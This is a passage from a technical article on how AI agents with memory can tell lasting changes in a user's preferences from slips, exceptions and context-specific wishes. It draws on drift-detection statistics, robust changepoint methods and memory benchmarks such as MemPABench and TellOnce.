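The ranges in the middle column cover four types of change, and those in the last column cover three prediction models on one dataset. DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with one model as with another. Across all their datasets, though, Iovine and colleagues rank DDM among the detectors that best limit false alarms and ADWIN among those more prone to them. Oda found the opposite. The two tests used different data, models and measures of false alarms. Oda's figure is a share of runs, while Iovine and colleagues rank detectors by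 the share of alarms that were false, not counting repeated alarms for the same change.

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate just because it rarely reacts. When Oda adjusted Page-Hinkley until it raised no false alarms on unchanging streams, it missed every change in one of the two sets of real drift. DDM raised false alarms at every setting. Iovine and colleagues likewise found no detector that was best on every measure.

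Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets before testing it on the seventh, so poor default settings don't explain their results. SEED and STEPD, which compare older errors with newer ones, did best overall. But for gradual changes, only 9% to 33% of their alarms were correct. Each run contained thousands of examples and only one change, so the detectors had many chances to raise false alarms. An agent has the same problem with a user whose preferences rarely change.

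Better performance after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was right. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) note that detectors that alarm more often tend to improve performance, up to a point, because they make models retrain on recent data. On a well-known dataset of electricity prices, a simple model with DDM was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.8% for always repeating the last correct answer. An agent that frequently resets its notes could look good for the same reason, since a user's next request often resembles the last one.

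Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that a detector's results depend on which stretches of data it compares, and that developers can rarely check whether a real change occurred. An agent can ask its user whether their preferences have changed, but not after every alarm.

### One user or many

Most of these tests assume far more data than one person provides. Cerqueira and colleagues used streams of 8,563 to 100,000 examples and allowed detectors 500 to 2,500 examples to notice an abrupt change. A user who receives 25 long answers a week would take 20 weeks to produce 500 responses. The tests also assume that the correct answer arrives after every prediction, but most users give no explicit feedback.

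For one user's corrections, this rules out Page-Hinkley with standard stream settings, and usually DDM. ADWIN is an option only if the agent has at least about 20 earlier responses, the change is large, and a delay of several dozen interactions does little harm. CUSUM or a Bayesian detector is usually the better choice, even with rough estimates of the objection rates, because those estimates provide information that ADWIN has to collect from the user.

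Drift detectors work much better on data pooled across users. Suppose 1,000 users each receive 25 long answers a week and the overall objection rate rises from 5% to 10%. With a week of earlier data and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's basic formula requires about 3,300 later responses to detect the rise, which arrive in less than a day. The formula assumes independent responses, so it would be less reliable if the same users respond many times or an event affects everyone at once.

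That alarm would not justify rewriting anyone's notes. The same rise could occur if 9% of users went from objecting to 5% of long answers to objecting to 60%, or if every user became slightly less patient. A new model that writes worse long answers could also cause it, as could a redesigned feedback button. Pooled monitoring is good for finding such problems in the service, and a developer can also use pooled data to estimate the objection rates that each user's detector needs.

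Pooling data within groups of similar users is a compromise between relying on one user's data and pooling everyone's. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes dueling bandits that group users by their estimated preferences as data arrive, then use the whole group's data to choose the next pair of options to compare. An agent with little data on a new user could similarly use a group's objection rates. But a user whose preferences have just changed may no longer belong in their old group, and the agent would need evidence from that user to find out.

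## Ignoring slips and isolated outliers

A single slip can set off a change detector. Suppose a user accepts 400 long answers in a row, then seems to object to one because they typed a complaint into the wrong window. In the Beta-Bernoulli detector from the Bayesian section, an objection has a probability of 1/402 if nothing has changed and 1/2 if a new run has just begun. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the detector therefore calculates a 67% probability that the preference has changed after this one message.

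CUSUM avoids this in the running example because an objection scores 2.48 and the threshold is 5.30. But if the developer set the old objection rate below 0.3%, a single objection would trigger an alarm. The same can happen when the agent measures something with no natural limit. Suppose it records how many words of each draft the user keeps. The average is 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and the agent watches for the average to fall to 300. If the noise is normal, a draft that ends up z standard deviations below 400 scores 2(z − 1). If the user cuts one draft to 100 words to fit it into a text message, that draft scores 10, almost twice the threshold.

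### Putting a limit on each observation

*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) studies this problem in readings from a probe as it went down a borehole. The readings jump when the probe enters a new layer of rock, but they also drop sharply when the probe malfunctions. Most earlier analyses of this dataset removed the faulty readings first, which isn't possible when changes must be detected during drilling.

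Their method divides the data into segments and gives each segment a typical value θ. It chooses the division that minimizes the sum of a loss for each observation y and a penalty c for each segment. The usual loss is the squared error, (y − θ)². Suppose the user has edited 40 drafts before cutting one to 100 words. In units of the noise variance, leaving that draft in the current segment adds about 35 to the sum. Starting a new segment adds only the penalty, which is 7.4 under a common rule (2 ln n for n observations), so the method reports a change.

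Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that the same thing happens with any loss that grows without limit as an observation moves away from θ. Keeping an outlier in its segment can add any amount of loss, while giving it a segment of its own adds at most two penalties, so a sufficiently extreme outlier will always get its own segment. This applies even to the absolute error and the Huber loss, two standard choices that penalise large errors less than the squared error does.

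The remedy is to cap the loss. They recommend the biweight loss, which equals the squared error up to a distance K from θ and K² beyond it. With K at two standard deviations, the 100-word draft adds at most 4 to the cost, less than the penalty of 7.4, so the algorithm reports no change.

A maximum loss also sets a minimum length for each segment. Merging a segment of L observations into its neighbour adds at most L × K² to the cost and saves one penalty, c, so a separate segment can lower the total cost only if L is greater than c/K². For the borehole data, the researchers set K to two standard deviations and the penalty to 70 times the noise variance, so a segment needed at least 18 readings. The method ignored the malfunctions and found all the obvious changes, but it detected most of them 21 to 27 readings late and the least pronounced one 40 readings late. For a user who receives 25 long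 answers a week, a delay of 21 to 27 answers would be about a week.

The biweight loss also depends on whether the unusual observations agree with one another. Three drafts cut to about 150 words each are stronger evidence of a new preference than three cut to 20, 90 and 190 words, because they fit a single new segment better. A CUSUM-style test that only limits each extreme value would treat the two cases much the same. But if a user makes similar cuts throughout a busy week, a method using the biweight loss may still report a change, because it can't distinguish a long exception from a lasting change.

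### Two robust Bayesian detectors

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, limit the effect of outliers on the standard run-length method. That method multiplies the weight of each run by π, the probability the run gave to the response that occurred. If π is close to zero, a single response can almost eliminate a run. Their version multiplies the weight by

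exp( π^β/β − S/(1 + β) )

where S is the sum of the run's predicted probabilities for all possible responses, each raised to the power 1 + β. The setting β controls the robustness, and the standard method returns as β approaches zero. When π is close to zero, the factor no longer is, so the old run survives an outlier. They make a similar change to what each run learns about its own parameters.

With β = 0.5, a single objection can multiply the odds of a new run over the old one by at most five, however rarely the user objected before. For the user who accepted 400 long answers, the probability of a change after one objection is then 4% instead of 67%.

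However, the new formula also makes the agent slower to respond when the change is real. The table uses the earlier example of the user who objected to two of the first 40 long answers, with a hazard rate of 0.01, and applies the new formula only to the run weights.

| Objections in a row | Probability of a change, standard | Probability of a change, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
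| 3 | 79% | 27% |
| 4 | 96% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | 76% |

An agent that acts at a probability of 75% would need five objections instead of three. A smaller β would shorten the delay but give less protection.

A more familiar remedy is to assume noise with heavy tails, which makes extreme values less surprising. Knoblauch and colleagues explain that this hardly helps, because heavy tails make an outlier more probable under both the old run and a new one, and the detector depends on the ratio of those two probabilities. For linear regression models, they prove that suitable settings prevent any single observation from making a change more likely than not.

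On the borehole data, more than 90% of the standard method's detections were false when it reported a change whenever zero was the most probable run length. With a better way of choosing the change points, it still marked eight outliers as changes. The robust version marked none, and its squared prediction error was 10% lower. In air pollution data from 29 London monitoring stations, the robust version found a single change, which coincided with the introduction of the congestion charge.

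This version is slow because it must approximate its beliefs at every step. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, made it more than ten times faster. They keep the formula for the run weights and change only the updates within each run, which give less weight to extreme values. These updates have an exact formula for many common models. The method uses the slope of the log-probability with respect to the observation, so it would suit word counts better than yes-or-no objections.

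Altamirano and colleagues tested their robust method on ten artificial series, each with 600 observations, six changes and 2% outliers. On average, 91% of its detections were correct, compared with 60% for the standard method, and it found slightly more of the real changes. Its average delay was longer, at 1.64 observations compared with 1.05, although they say that robustness caused no delay. With only ten series and widely varying delays, this difference could easily be due to chance.

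They also used minute-by-minute data from the day in 2013 when hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index dropped 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method reported three changes that day, and the robust one reported none.

### When something else changes for good

An isolated slip lasts only one message, but an irrelevant change can persist. For example, a redesigned feedback button can permanently raise a user's objection rate, and robust detectors would eventually report this as a change.

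Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, look for a critical change while ignoring a nuisance change. Their practical example is a motor whose vibrations change when a bearing fails, but also when the load on the motor increases. Either change can come first, so the model needs four distributions:

| | No nuisance change | After a nuisance change |
|---|---|---|
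| No critical change | f | fₙ |
| After a critical change | g | gₙ |

For the agent, f is the 5% objection rate, g is the 60% rate after a preference change, fₙ is the rate after the redesign alone, and gₙ is the rate after both.

For each recent point at which the critical change might have happened, the rule calculates the probability of the responses since then under g and under gₙ and takes the larger. It divides this by the highest probability those responses could have without a critical change, allowing the nuisance change to occur at whatever point fits them best. The alarm goes off when the logarithm of this ratio reaches a threshold b for any starting point. An objection therefore counts as evidence of a new preference only to the extent that the redesign can't account for it.

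Whenever the nuisance change happens, the average run length is at least e^b/2. The worst-case delay is approximately b/I for large b, where I is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence of g or gₙ from f or fₙ. To guarantee 200 interactions between false alarms, b must be ln 400, or 5.99. Suppose that a user whose preference has changed objects to at least 60% of long answers after the redesign too. The approximate worst-case delays are then:

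| Objection rate after the redesign alone | Long answers needed to detect a new preference |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 40% | 74 |
| 60% | No number is enough |

In the last row, fₙ and g are identical, so objections alone cannot show whether the user or the button has changed. Lau and Tay prove that their rule is asymptotically optimal if the divergence of g from fₙ is greater than the smallest of the other three divergences. No row in the table meets this condition, because the redesign and the new preference both raise the same rate. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, and in simulations that broke the condition, the rule had shorter delays than the alternatives when false alarms were rare.

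If the log records when the redesign happened, the agent can instead run ordinary CUSUM with one pair of rates before that date and another after it. It could also look for evidence the redesign wouldn't affect, such as how much of each draft the user deletes.

A simpler approach is to run separate CUSUM detectors for the two kinds of change, but if one of them gives the wrong result for the nuisance change, the agent then looks for the wrong critical change. On real motor-bearing data, Lau and Tay's rule was only one to four readings faster than the alternatives, because a faulty bearing vibrates very differently from a sound one. Preferences are unlikely to be so easy to separate from other causes.

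### Changes that come and go

A busy week raises the objection rate temporarily. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, model such a temporary change as a switch to another distribution for N observations, followed by a return to the original. The maximum-likelihood approach leads to ordinary CUSUM, CUSUM over a recent window, or a sum of the scores of the latest few observations, depending on what is known about N.

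Ordinary CUSUM therefore reacts strongly to temporary changes. If a user objects to long answers at the 60% rate for just five answers, the detector in the running example has a 68% chance of raising an alarm during those five answers, even if its total starts at zero.

Sokolov and colleagues mainly have in mind threats such as cyberattacks, where an alarm that comes too late is worthless. They propose maximising the chance of detection within a fixed time. Instead of the average run length, they use the kind of limit that Polunchenko and colleagues suggest, on the chance of a false alarm in any m consecutive interactions if none has happened before:

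sup over ℓ of P(T ≤ ℓ + m | T > ℓ)

where T is the time of the alarm and nothing has changed. If this chance is at most α, the average run length is at least 1 + m(1/α − 1). A limit of 5% over any 50 long answers therefore guarantees an average of at least 951.

Detecting the end of a temporary change matters at least as much for an agent's memory. The agent could keep the old note after an alarm and run a second CUSUM with the two rates swapped. An acceptance would then score 0.87 and an objection −2.48, so seven accepted long answers in a row would signal a return to the old preference. This works only if the agent still writes some long answers.

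### How people treat surprises

People can learn a lot from a surprise in one setting and almost nothing from a similar surprise in another. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), 39 people played a game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball at a time. Before each shot, they placed a shield where they expected the ball to land.

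In the change-point condition, the cannon had a 14% chance per shot of turning to a random new direction and otherwise kept its aim, so a ball that landed far from the shield usually meant that the next ones would land there too. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly and 14% of the balls landed at random, so a distant ball was almost useless for predicting where the next one would land.

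The researchers measured learning by the learning rate, the fraction of the distance to the last ball by which a participant moved the shield. In their model of ideal behaviour for the oddball condition, the learning rate is

α = τ − Ωτ

where τ is the share of the uncertainty about the next shot that comes from not knowing the cannon's aim, and Ω is the probability that the last ball was an oddball. Ω depends on the prediction error δ:

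Ω = (H/2π) / [ H/2π + (1 − H) × N(δ; 0, σ²/(1 − τ)) ]

Here H is the 14% rate of oddballs, N is the normal density, σ is the ordinary spread of the shots, and angles are in radians. Suppose τ is 0.3 and σ is 10 degrees. If the ball lands 10 degrees from the shield, it has a 2% probability of being an oddball, and the player should move the shield by 2.9 degrees. If it lands 40 degrees away, the probability is 79%, and the player should move the shield by only 2.6 degrees. In the change-point condition, the model instead raises the learning rate after a large error, because earlier shots no longer help to predict the next one.

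Participants broadly followed this pattern, though they varied a good deal. Across both conditions, surprise had no consistent effect on learning (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03), but its effect depended strongly on the condition (interaction 0.71, standard error 0.07). Surprising shots produced a stronger P300, an electrical brain response about a third of a second after an event, in both conditions. A stronger P300 predicted more learning when the cannon's aim could jump and less when there were oddballs.

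Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 63 participants who predicted colours, reported in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*. The researchers measured arousal through pupil size and brain activity. The table gives effect sizes for the link between arousal and learning (Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across participants).

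| Measure of arousal | When surprises marked change points | When surprises were oddballs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 0.41, more learning | 0.32, less learning |
| Pupil size | 0.40, more learning | 0.32, less learning |
| Both combined | 0.66, more learning | 0.30, less learning |

These effects are small to moderate. The two conditions differed much more in how participants themselves learned from surprises (d = 1.22).

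Li and colleagues argue that a change point requires one mental switch, to a new state, while an oddball also requires a switch back before the next prediction. In line with this, pupils widened more around the next prediction after oddballs than after change points (d = 0.32). An agent that makes an exception needs a similar step so that its next answer returns to the old preference.

How much to learn from a surprise therefore depends on how often preferences change as well as on the size of the surprise. In the running example, a single objection has about a 2% chance of marking a change if changes happen once in 660 answers, and about a 33% chance if they happen once in 25.

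Participants in both experiments had a large advantage over an agent, because the researchers told them which kind of surprise to expect. The cannon players also practised with the cannon in view. An agent has to work out from a few corrections whether a user tends to change preferences or to make exceptions. These experiments don't show how well people would do that.

### Corrections that fit no hypothesis

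Some corrections are hard to interpret because they concern something the agent doesn't track. Suppose an agent tracks only whether the user wants long or short answers, and the user deletes a paragraph because it mentions a colleague's salary. The answer is now shorter, but the user wasn't trying to shorten it.

Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose this exact edit has a probability of 0.001 if the user wants short answers and 0.0001 if the user wants long ones. An agent that starts with equal odds would become 91% sure that the user wants short answers, although neither hypothesis explains the edit well.

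In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this problem in robots that learn from people, including from pushes to the robot's arm while it is moving. Most such robots assume that one of their hypotheses about what the person wants is right, even when they are unsure which one. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well its hypotheses can explain what the person did, which they call situational confidence. The robot learns from a push as usual if one of its hypotheses explains it well, and learns less if none does. They applied the approach to a seven-joint arm, using both physical corrections and demonstrations of how to move.

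An assistant could get a similar effect by adding a "something else" hypothesis. If the salary edit had a probability of 0.01 under that hypothesis and all three hypotheses started out equally likely, "something else" would end up with 90% of the probability and "wants short answers" with 9%. The assistant would then barely change its note about length.

Learning less from unexplained corrections protects the agent from being misled by slips and by preferences it hasn't considered. But it could make the agent ignore a real change indefinitely if none of its hypotheses describes the new preference. The agent should therefore keep the corrections it can't explain. If several of them are similar, they are unlikely to be slips, and the agent probably needs a new hypothesis, such as a preference that holds only in certain situations.

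## Recognising preferences that hold only in some contexts

Suppose a user who has long accepted detailed answers starts objecting to them, but only when the agent is preparing notes for a daily standup (a short team meeting). The agent should keep the general preference for detail and add a narrower one for short standup notes. An agent that can only mark the old preference as "changed" or "unchanged" can't do this. Marking it as changed would remove detail the user still wants in design reviews, and marking it as unchanged would leave tomorrow's standup notes too long.

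A preference's scope is the set of situations in which it applies. Narrowing the scope is different from replacing the preference. When simulated users switched context, Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE system narrowed the scope 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a memory system that replaces old claims with new ones.

### Storing old preferences for later

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied learners whose task depends on a hidden context, a circumstance that affects the right answer but that the learner can't observe directly. For example, the rules for predicting the weather may vary with the season, and a learner that forgets its winter rules every spring has to relearn them the next winter.

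Their program FLORA3 learns from a window of recent examples and stores a copy of its current rules whenever they seem stable. It suspects a change when its predictions get worse or its rules suddenly become more complicated. It then drops the oldest 20% of the window and searches its store in three steps:

1. Among the stored sets of rules that fit the latest example, it picks the one that best fits the window.
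2. It adapts that set to the examples in the window and removes any rules that no longer match.
3. It adopts the result if this is simpler than the current set.

The old rules are only a starting point, because a context that returns may differ a little from how it was before.

Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3 on three rules for classifying blocks, such as "small and red". The correct rule changed every 40 examples, and the sequence of three rules ran three times. Once the rules began to repeat, FLORA3 nearly always recovered faster than a version that did not store old rules. But it did worse when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old rule by mistake. It usually stored between four and seven sets of rules, and never exactly three.

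FLORA3 was unstable because a single mislabelled example could invalidate a good rule. A later version, FLORA4, keeps a rule as long as its overall record is good enough. It reacted slightly more slowly to changes than FLORA3, but recovered much better when 20% of the examples had random labels.

A store of old preferences would help with a user who objects to long answers only during a busy week. After that week, the agent could restore "wants long answers" once the user has accepted a few, instead of relearning how often the user objects.

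FLORA3 uses only one set of rules at a time, so it works best when each context lasts a while. It would suit a user who wants short answers throughout a holiday, but not one who moves between standup notes and design reviews several times a day, because the agent would have to detect every switch from new objections. The agent can usually observe this kind of context from what the user has asked for and, often, who will read it, so it can attach the preference to those features. Other contexts are hidden from the agent, such as whether the user is reading on a phone.

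### Weighing a change, an exception and an error

The running example can show how an agent might choose between the three explanations of an objection. Suppose that at each interaction:

- there is a 1% chance that the user's preference changes for good, after which they object to 60% of long answers;
- there is a 4% chance that the context is exceptional, in which case the user objects to 90% of long answers;
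- there is a 1.4% chance of an objection that is an error.

When a user hasn't changed, exceptions and errors together produce objections at the usual rate of 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.014 = 5%. CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule treat that 5% as a single kind of noise, while this calculation separates exceptions from errors.

After a user objects once, the agent compares how probable the objection was under each explanation. The tables here leave out factors of 0.99, which hardly affect the results.

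| Explanation | Calculation | Probability after one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 | 11% |
| Exception | 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036 | 64% |
| Error | 0.014 | 25% |

Each probability is the explanation's share of the total, 0.056. A single objection is therefore most likely to be an exception.

The effect of a second objection depends on the context in which it occurs. A user whose preference hasn't changed has the usual 5% chance of objecting in a context unrelated to that of the first objection, but a 90% chance in the same context if that context really is exceptional.

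| Possible history | Second objection in an unrelated context | Second objection in the same context |
|---|---|---|
| Change before the first objection | 0.006 × 0.60 = 0.0036 | 0.006 × 0.60 = 0.0036 |
| Change between the two objections | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0003 | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0003 |
| No change, and the first was an exception | 0.036 × 0.05 = 0.0018 | 0.036 × 0.90 = 0.0324 |
| No change, and the first was an error | 0.014 × 0.05 = 0.0007 | 0.014 × 0.05 = 0.0007 |
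| Total | 0.0064 | 0.0370 |

If the contexts are unrelated, the probability of a lasting change is 0.0039/0.0064, or 61%. A third objection in another unrelated context raises it to 95%. Shiryaev's rule gave the same three figures with this hazard rate, because it treats every objection by an unchanged user as an independent event.

If both objections come in the same context, the probability of an exception tied to that context is 0.0324/0.0370, or about 88%. The probability of a lasting change is 11%, the same as after the first objection. The second objection lowers the probability of an error from 25% to 2%, but it does little to distinguish a lasting change from an exception, since the user would probably object again in either case.

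The contexts in which a user objects matter as well as the number of objections. CUSUM doesn't take context into account, so two objections in a row total 4.97 wherever they occur. In the three-way calculation, two objections to long standup notes followed by one in an unrelated context give a 61% probability of a lasting change. One objection in each of two unrelated contexts gives the same probability, so the repeated objection about standups added almost nothing to it.

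The answers a user accepts are also evidence. If the user objects to two long standup notes and then accepts a long answer about something else, the probability of a lasting change falls from 11% to 5%.

The 88% depends on how common exceptions are. Suppose exceptional contexts make up only 1% of interactions and errors 4.1%, which keeps the overall objection rate at 5%. After two objections in the same context, the probability of an exception is then only 58%, and the probability of a lasting change is 28%. How the agent should act on these probabilities depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

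The agent also has to decide which contexts count as the same. If it treats Monday's standup and Tuesday's as unrelated, it will calculate a 61% probability of a lasting change instead of 11%. If it groups everything under "work", it may mistake a lasting change for an exception, because objections to standup notes, emails and reports will all seem to come from one context.

### When an agent's memory loses the context

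*Why Bother Me Again?* introduces MemPABench, a benchmark published in October 2026 that tests whether agents keep preferences in the right context. Li and colleagues based its four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, then anonymised them so that models couldn't guess their preferences.

Each user has 14 preferences, such as how much the agent should write, and each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life. Of the 56 user–preference pairs, 18 have different settings in the two contexts. For example, one user wants short answers at work and detailed ones in their personal life.

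We can't infer from the 18 pairs how often real people's preferences differ between contexts, because the researchers took most settings from television scripts and chose 25 of the 112 themselves. The work setting for the user who wants short answers is based mainly on one scene, in which the character asks about the origins of a holiday and then cuts off a long explanation.

Each agent goes through 99 sessions covering four simulated months. Users reveal their preferences by reacting to what the agent does. Five scripted events per user each change one preference. Afterwards, the agent gets a new task for every preference in each context and must choose a setting.

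Li and colleagues tested four models with four kinds of memory. File memory condenses the history into a text file, which the agent reads in full every time. Simple retrieval searches the raw messages. Mem0 and MemOS are existing systems that store and search notes. The last two columns of the table cover only the 18 pairs whose settings differ.

| Memory | Correct choices | Correct in both contexts | One context's setting used in both |
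|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 7.4% |

Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time. Only file memory clearly improved accuracy over having no memory, by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). Agents with file memory also followed changes better, choosing correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory.

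But file memory also made agents apply preferences outside their context. In 26.9% of the pairs that differed, the agent carried the correct setting for one context into the other. The last column excludes cases where that setting was the model's default. The rate was 20.8 points higher than for agents without memory, with an interval from 10.2 to 31.9. The drop in pairs with both contexts correct is less certain, since its interval includes zero.

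In one case, a user asked the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The agent recorded this in its memory file as a general rule. When the user later made a correction at work, the agent recorded it only as an exception for closely related items. In a later work task, the user wanted all the topics together, but three of the four models chose one at a time in every run. The agent had stored both corrections but recorded the first one too broadly.

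The three retrieval systems mostly avoided this problem because they rarely supplied a preference. In a sample of test tasks, the agent's input contained an applicable preference in 54% of cases with file memory and about 2% with retrieval. The retrieval systems searched for text related to the user's latest message and mainly found the content of earlier tasks. In two cases the researchers examined closely, all three systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it.

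When Li and colleagues gave the models the correct setting directly, the models chose it 99% of the time. Most of the wrong choices therefore came from what the memory recorded or supplied.

Applying a preference broadly is often right. In MemPABench, 38 of the 56 pairs have the same setting in both contexts, so an agent that copied every work setting into personal life would be correct on 68% of the pairs. This may explain why file memory improved choices overall but not on the pairs that differed. When an agent has evidence from only one context, applying the preference broadly is a reasonable default, as long as the agent can narrow the scope later.

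Sometimes an agent should recognise an exception before the user objects. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stored user profile and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a loan application.

Four leading models of the time nevertheless applied between 41% (GPT-5.2) and 86% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the preferences they should have left out. All four could recall the stored preferences perfectly, so the problem was deciding when to use them. In the two model families that the researchers compared with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning made the models apply more of the suitable preferences but also more of the unsuitable ones.

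A prompt to use only suitable preferences helped much more. It reduced misuse from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2, while proper use fell by less than four percentage points in all four models. But the prompt works only where the model can rely on general knowledge, such as how people write to banks. General knowledge doesn't include a particular user's preference for short answers at work, so the agent has to store that context with the preference.

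### Turning a correction into a rule with a scope

TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues' system for coding agents, stores each rule's scope as part of the rule. It first checks whether a new message might contain a correction. If so, it reads recent messages from the same session to work out what the user meant, then compares the correction with its existing rules. It can keep, revise or replace a rule, or add a new one.

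Each rule in TellOnce records the behaviour the user wants, its scope, any conditions and exceptions, and the user's words that support it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" can become a rule for that project after a single message. If a user who has asked for concise answers later writes "be detailed this time", the rule stays the same, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" revises it. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, and TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

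Where possible, TellOnce also prepares a check that specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. It tests each check on three to nine examples, including at least one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce rejects the check if any label differs from the expected answer. In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that apply, shows them to the agent and can ask for a revision if a check finds a violation.

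Zhou and colleagues ran a diagnostic on six models, using 19 tasks with 29 preference checks from one user's history with coding agents. Agents with a standard memory system (Mem0) often violated the user's preferences, and the diagnostic also included other ways of supplying those preferences.

| What the agent received | Preference checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
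| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made no real difference, perhaps because there were only 29 rules. The last version improved compliance by 16 points, but it added both an explicit scope and checks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In the main experiments, three simulated users whose preferences included conditions and exceptions corrected the agents during a series of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the share of test questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference, for TellOnce and for PGMem, the best of the other memory systems.

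| Model | Agent tasks (ClawArena): PGMem | Agent tasks: TellOnce | Travel planning (MemoryArena): PGMem | Travel planning: TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 68.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had fewer violations in every case and did about as well on the tasks themselves. However, this measure counts only failures to follow a preference that applies, so an agent that used a rule outside its scope would not get a worse score. The results therefore show that agents using TellOnce follow their rules more often, but not whether TellOnce avoids the overuse that MemPABench found with file memory.

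Zhou and colleagues separately tested how well TellOnce extracts scope, using 192 instructions that expressed 24 behaviours in eight ways each. TellOnce rejected all 48 instructions that concerned a single task, accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, and correctly held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. Its decision, scope and conditions were all correct for 175 of the 192 instructions.

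The researchers wrote these instructions so that their wording determined the right answer. If a user says "keep it short" without explanation, TellOnce may be unable to determine the scope and so create no rule, and it never combines such complaints from separate sessions into a rule. An agent could combine the two approaches by using the user's stated scope when there is one and otherwise counting the contexts in which objections occur.

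### Rules that are too narrow

An agent can also make its rules so narrow that it never reuses what it learns. If the user objects to a long summary for Tuesday's standup and the agent records a preference about Tuesday standups, the user will have to object again on Wednesday.

Dividing the evidence too finely also makes the agent slower to detect real changes. Suppose a user makes ten kinds of request and the agent runs a separate CUSUM detector for each. If the user comes to prefer short answers for everything, each detector needs about 5.4 long answers to detect the change. The user would receive about 54 long answers before the agent had adapted everywhere, compared with about five if it pooled the evidence. Using separate detectors would not reduce the number of false alarms per answer, because the false-alarm rate for each answer is the same whichever detector receives it.

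A large number of narrow rules is also hard to manage. When Zhou and colleagues increased TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497, it selected 80% of the rules relevant to a task, down from 93%, and 70% of the rules it selected were relevant, down from 85%. In another test of 16 real corrections, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, but it also identified the right rule to update in only 13 cases. Most errors occurred when several rules were closely related, which is more likely when one broad preference has become a dozen narrow ones.

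Statisticians use a compromise called partial pooling. Each context starts from the user's overall objection rate and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. A simple version estimates the objection rate in a context as

(k × overall rate + objections in this context) / (k + long answers in this context)

where k is the number of long answers that the overall rate counts for. Suppose the overall rate is 5% and the user has objected to all three long standup notes so far. With k = 2, the estimated rate for standups is 62%, so the agent would probably switch to short notes. With k = 50, it is only 10%. Setting k to zero treats every context separately, while a very large k amounts to a single rule for everything.

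The best value of k depends on how much people's preferences really vary between contexts. A developer could estimate this variation from many users' logs, since one user rarely provides enough data.

The agent can also apply the formula at several levels. The estimate for standup notes could start from the rate for all work writing, which itself starts from the overall rate. If the user later objects to long status reports and long emails to colleagues, the estimate for work writing rises. The agent would then be more likely to start with a short draft when the user first asks for a project proposal. Its answers in personal conversations would change much less.

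## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

When an agent estimates a 61% probability that a user's preference has changed, whether it should rewrite its note also depends on how much harm it would do by discarding a correct note and how much by keeping an outdated one.

A false alarm makes the agent behave wrongly until someone notices. In the earlier example, a user who still likes long answers asks for more detail after one short answer in ten, so the first hint of a mistake comes after ten short answers on average. The user then has to repeat a correction they made months ago, perhaps several times. If the agent deleted the old note, it has also lost a true preference and may have to relearn it. The new note can affect other tasks too, as when agents with file memory applied a work setting to personal life.

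Users tend to notice a missed change sooner, because every unwanted long answer gives them another chance to object. But an outdated memory can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA* (2026), agents that only added entries to their memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after a user's preferences completely reversed, compared with 83.7% for agents without memory. Letting the latest entry override earlier ones raised success to 68.6%, still below the agents without memory. An outdated entry remains relevant to the user's request, so a search keeps retrieving it.

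### How a saved claim affects later conversations

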